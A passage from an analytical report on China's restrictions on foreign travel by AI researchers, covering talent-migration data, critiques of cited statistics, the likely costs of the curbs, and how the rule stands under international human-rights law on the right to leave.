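The results differ mainly because the researchers chose their samples differently. The Carnegie researchers started with people in the United States and checked who had left. The Hoover researchers started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, most of whom would be expected to live in China. The 70.3 per cent is therefore not a return rate for Chinese researchers in general. The Carnegie sample is a better guide to that rate, although it is small and covers only people who were already successful in 2019.

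The Hoover study is more useful for showing where DeepSeek's staff trained. In 2025, 111 of the 201 DeepSeek authors it covered (55 per cent) had only ever had Chinese affiliations; in the update, the share was 53.5 per cent (145 of 271). Of the 49 in the first study with American experience, 31 had spent just one year in the United States. DeepSeek could evidently build strong models with a team that had mostly trained in China, so keeping its engineers there would not necessarily cut them off from the training they need.

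These figures may understate how domestic the team is. The study took its career data from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, and lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the team's current American employers. Both are unlikely employers for a DeepSeek author. OpenAlex may have confused some authors with other people of the same name, which would give them foreign careers they never had.

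Other data suggest that more Chinese researchers were staying in China before the travel curbs reached private firms. Between the 2019 and 2022 NeurIPS conferences, the share of sampled researchers at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang caution that the evidence for this trend is limited.

The United States still relied heavily on Chinese graduates. They made up 27 per cent of the researchers at American institutions in the 2019 sample. By 2022 the share was 38 per cent, according to a Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Both trends are possible because the number of leading researchers from China was growing fast.

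### The 89 per cent fall in the AI Index

The Next Web also cites a much larger change, an 89 per cent drop since 2017 in the migration of AI talent to the United States. It treats the drop as part of a "steady inward concentration of talent" that helps explain Beijing's policy. The figure comes from Stanford HAI's annual collection of AI statistics, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The figure does not support The Next Web's conclusion.

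The drop is in net flow, which the report's section on mobility measures as arrivals minus departures. The report's highlights describe the drop as a fall in the number of researchers and developers "moving to the United States", and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* uses similar words. But net flow can fall sharply even if arrivals barely change. If 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave one year, the net gain is 300. If 950 arrive and 917 leave the next year, the net gain is 33, a fall of 89 per cent, although arrivals have fallen by just 5 per cent.

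The American net flow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These figures are 12-month averages and probably count people per month, since every country's 2025 value is a multiple of one-twelfth. If so, the United States still gained about 312 people in 2025, on top of the roughly 220,000 AI authors and inventors already there. The text gives no value for 2017, but an 89 per cent fall from that year's value to 26.0 implies a starting figure of about 236.

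The data also leave out China. They come from the company Zeki, which tracks 658,000 people in 21 other countries, according to the appendix to Stanford HAI's report. The report gives no figure for moves between China and the United States, so the 89 per cent figure cannot show that fewer Chinese researchers are going to the United States or that talent is gathering in China.

The most recent figures may also change. Zeki relies on people's online career profiles and assumes they have not moved until a profile shows otherwise. Many people update their profiles late, so some 2025 moves may not have appeared yet. The data also end before Bloomberg reported the approval rule, so they cannot show its effects.

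### Observed and predicted costs

Critics expect the controls to drive away some of the people China wants to keep. By late 2026 this was still a forecast.

The most immediate worry is that the curbs will hurt recruitment. The German technology site heise predicts in *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* that Chinese companies could become less attractive to specialists who want international careers. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* relays a similar warning from Bloomberg about keeping prized engineers. Neither article describes anyone who turned down or left a job because of the curbs.

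China has trouble attracting researchers from abroad. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Straits Times, reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite move. This was despite China's new visa for scientists and generous research grants. That figure predates the approval rule, so other causes must explain at least most of the gap.

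Bloomberg's September report, in the InternetUA extracts, predicts that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. The authorities restrict people they consider important, so a doctoral student in Beijing who expects to become important has a reason to leave before the restrictions apply to her. Even if more students want to leave, the number who do may not rise, because the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners.

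Researchers already abroad may also decide not to return. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* warns that those who go back to China can lose the freedom to leave. The Manus founders, who lived in Singapore, could not leave China for months after a meeting in Beijing.

Losing even a few returnees could hurt China. Only ten of the 100 researchers in the Carnegie sample went to China, but two of them founded companies and five became professors at leading universities. One was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. If the curbs discouraged one person like Yang from returning, China could lose more than it gained by preventing several conversations abroad. No available data show whether the curbs have discouraged anyone from returning.

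The effect on collaboration is partly visible, because some executives had already cancelled or avoided trips before 2026. The wider effect is harder to measure. Li, a researcher at RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, told CNA in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that with visa rules, export controls and travel scrutiny combined, leading researchers and founders might still be able to cross borders, but students and mid-career engineers would move less. Tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together, would then stop circulating. China's approval rule could have a different effect, since it applies first to the leading people Li thought might still travel.

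Public employees' reactions to travel controls are a poor guide to what AI staff will do. Those who told The New York Times that they would not resign over their passports had secure jobs and probably few offers from abroad, while a leading AI engineer may have several.

Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told Lianhe Zaobao in May 2026 that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, according to Nusca. He seems to have said this before Bloomberg published its report, so he was probably giving a general view, not responding to the new rule. Chinese companies are using incentives. ByteDance has offered its AI team special stock options, and a Chinese robotics start-up advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist, according to Semafor.

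Data on researchers' movements partly support Ma. Chinese institutions increased their share of top researchers between 2019 and 2022, before any reported travel controls on private AI staff. Sheehan and Zhuang point to the better research jobs now available in China, though American visa restrictions and the pandemic also discouraged people from going abroad. Good pay makes an engineer less likely to emigrate, but a well-paid engineer can still disclose sensitive information at a conference.

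Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, attributes the United States' advantage to openness, meaning its ability to attract foreign talent, keep it and use it well, and warns that recent restrictions have reduced this openness. The comparison with China is imperfect because American rules mainly restrict who can enter, while China's restrict who can leave. But both can make a country less attractive to people who have a choice.

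### The right to leave in international law

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both recognise the right to leave one's own country. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Under the covenant, a government may restrict the right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights.

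According to Human Rights Watch, the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, applies these conditions by requiring that a restriction be non-discriminatory and necessary for a legitimate aim. The restriction must also be proportionate to that aim and the least restrictive way to achieve it. The government must explain specifically how a person's departure would threaten national security. In its 1999 comment on freedom of movement, the committee wrote that a government cannot stop someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets.

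Human Rights Watch argued in February 2025 that China's broad national security grounds for refusing passports and departures do not meet these standards. Its argument was not about AI staff, but the approval rule for them has some of the same weaknesses. Nobody has published the rule, so it is hard to describe as a restriction "provided by law". Chinese law also provides only weak rights to notice and appeal, so it is difficult for an engineer to challenge an official's reasons.

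Necessity and proportionality depend more on the trip. Officials could reasonably justify refusing to let the designer of an unreleased model visit a foreign competitor. Making the same person ask permission for every family holiday is much harder to justify, when the company could use a confidentiality agreement, a pre-departure briefing or a laptop with no sensitive files. The rule covering family members is even harder to justify, because a spouse or child may know nothing about the technology.

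China's government has not publicly defended the AI approvals, but it could argue that Article 12 does not bind it because it has signed the covenant but not ratified it. A state that has only signed a treaty has the much weaker duty to avoid defeating its purpose. Human Rights Watch argues that the Universal Declaration is widely considered to reflect customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty. However, no international court is likely to enforce that law against China.

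The covenant's security exception offers a better defence, because advanced AI has military uses and protecting it can be a legitimate aim. But Order No. 841 also lists "development interests" among its purposes, and the covenant does not allow restrictions for economic development.

Beijing could also argue that its rivals restrict talent. Zhao Minghao and Chen Yutong (2026), in *大国竞争下美国科技人才政策的重塑及其影响*, describe how the United States has tightened visas and limited research cooperation with China. These measures mostly affect who can enter or work in America, while Article 12 protects the right to leave. The Australian Institute of International Affairs acknowledges that Western governments check the movements of people with security clearances, so the comparison works better for China's secret-related personnel than for engineers who hold no state secrets. Zhao and Chen, both at Fudan University,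 recommend that China stay open to cooperation and make its own system more attractive.

Officials could argue that requiring approval is not a ban, since people can still travel once they have it. The strength of this defence depends on how often the authorities refuse requests and how long they take to decide, and China has published neither figure.
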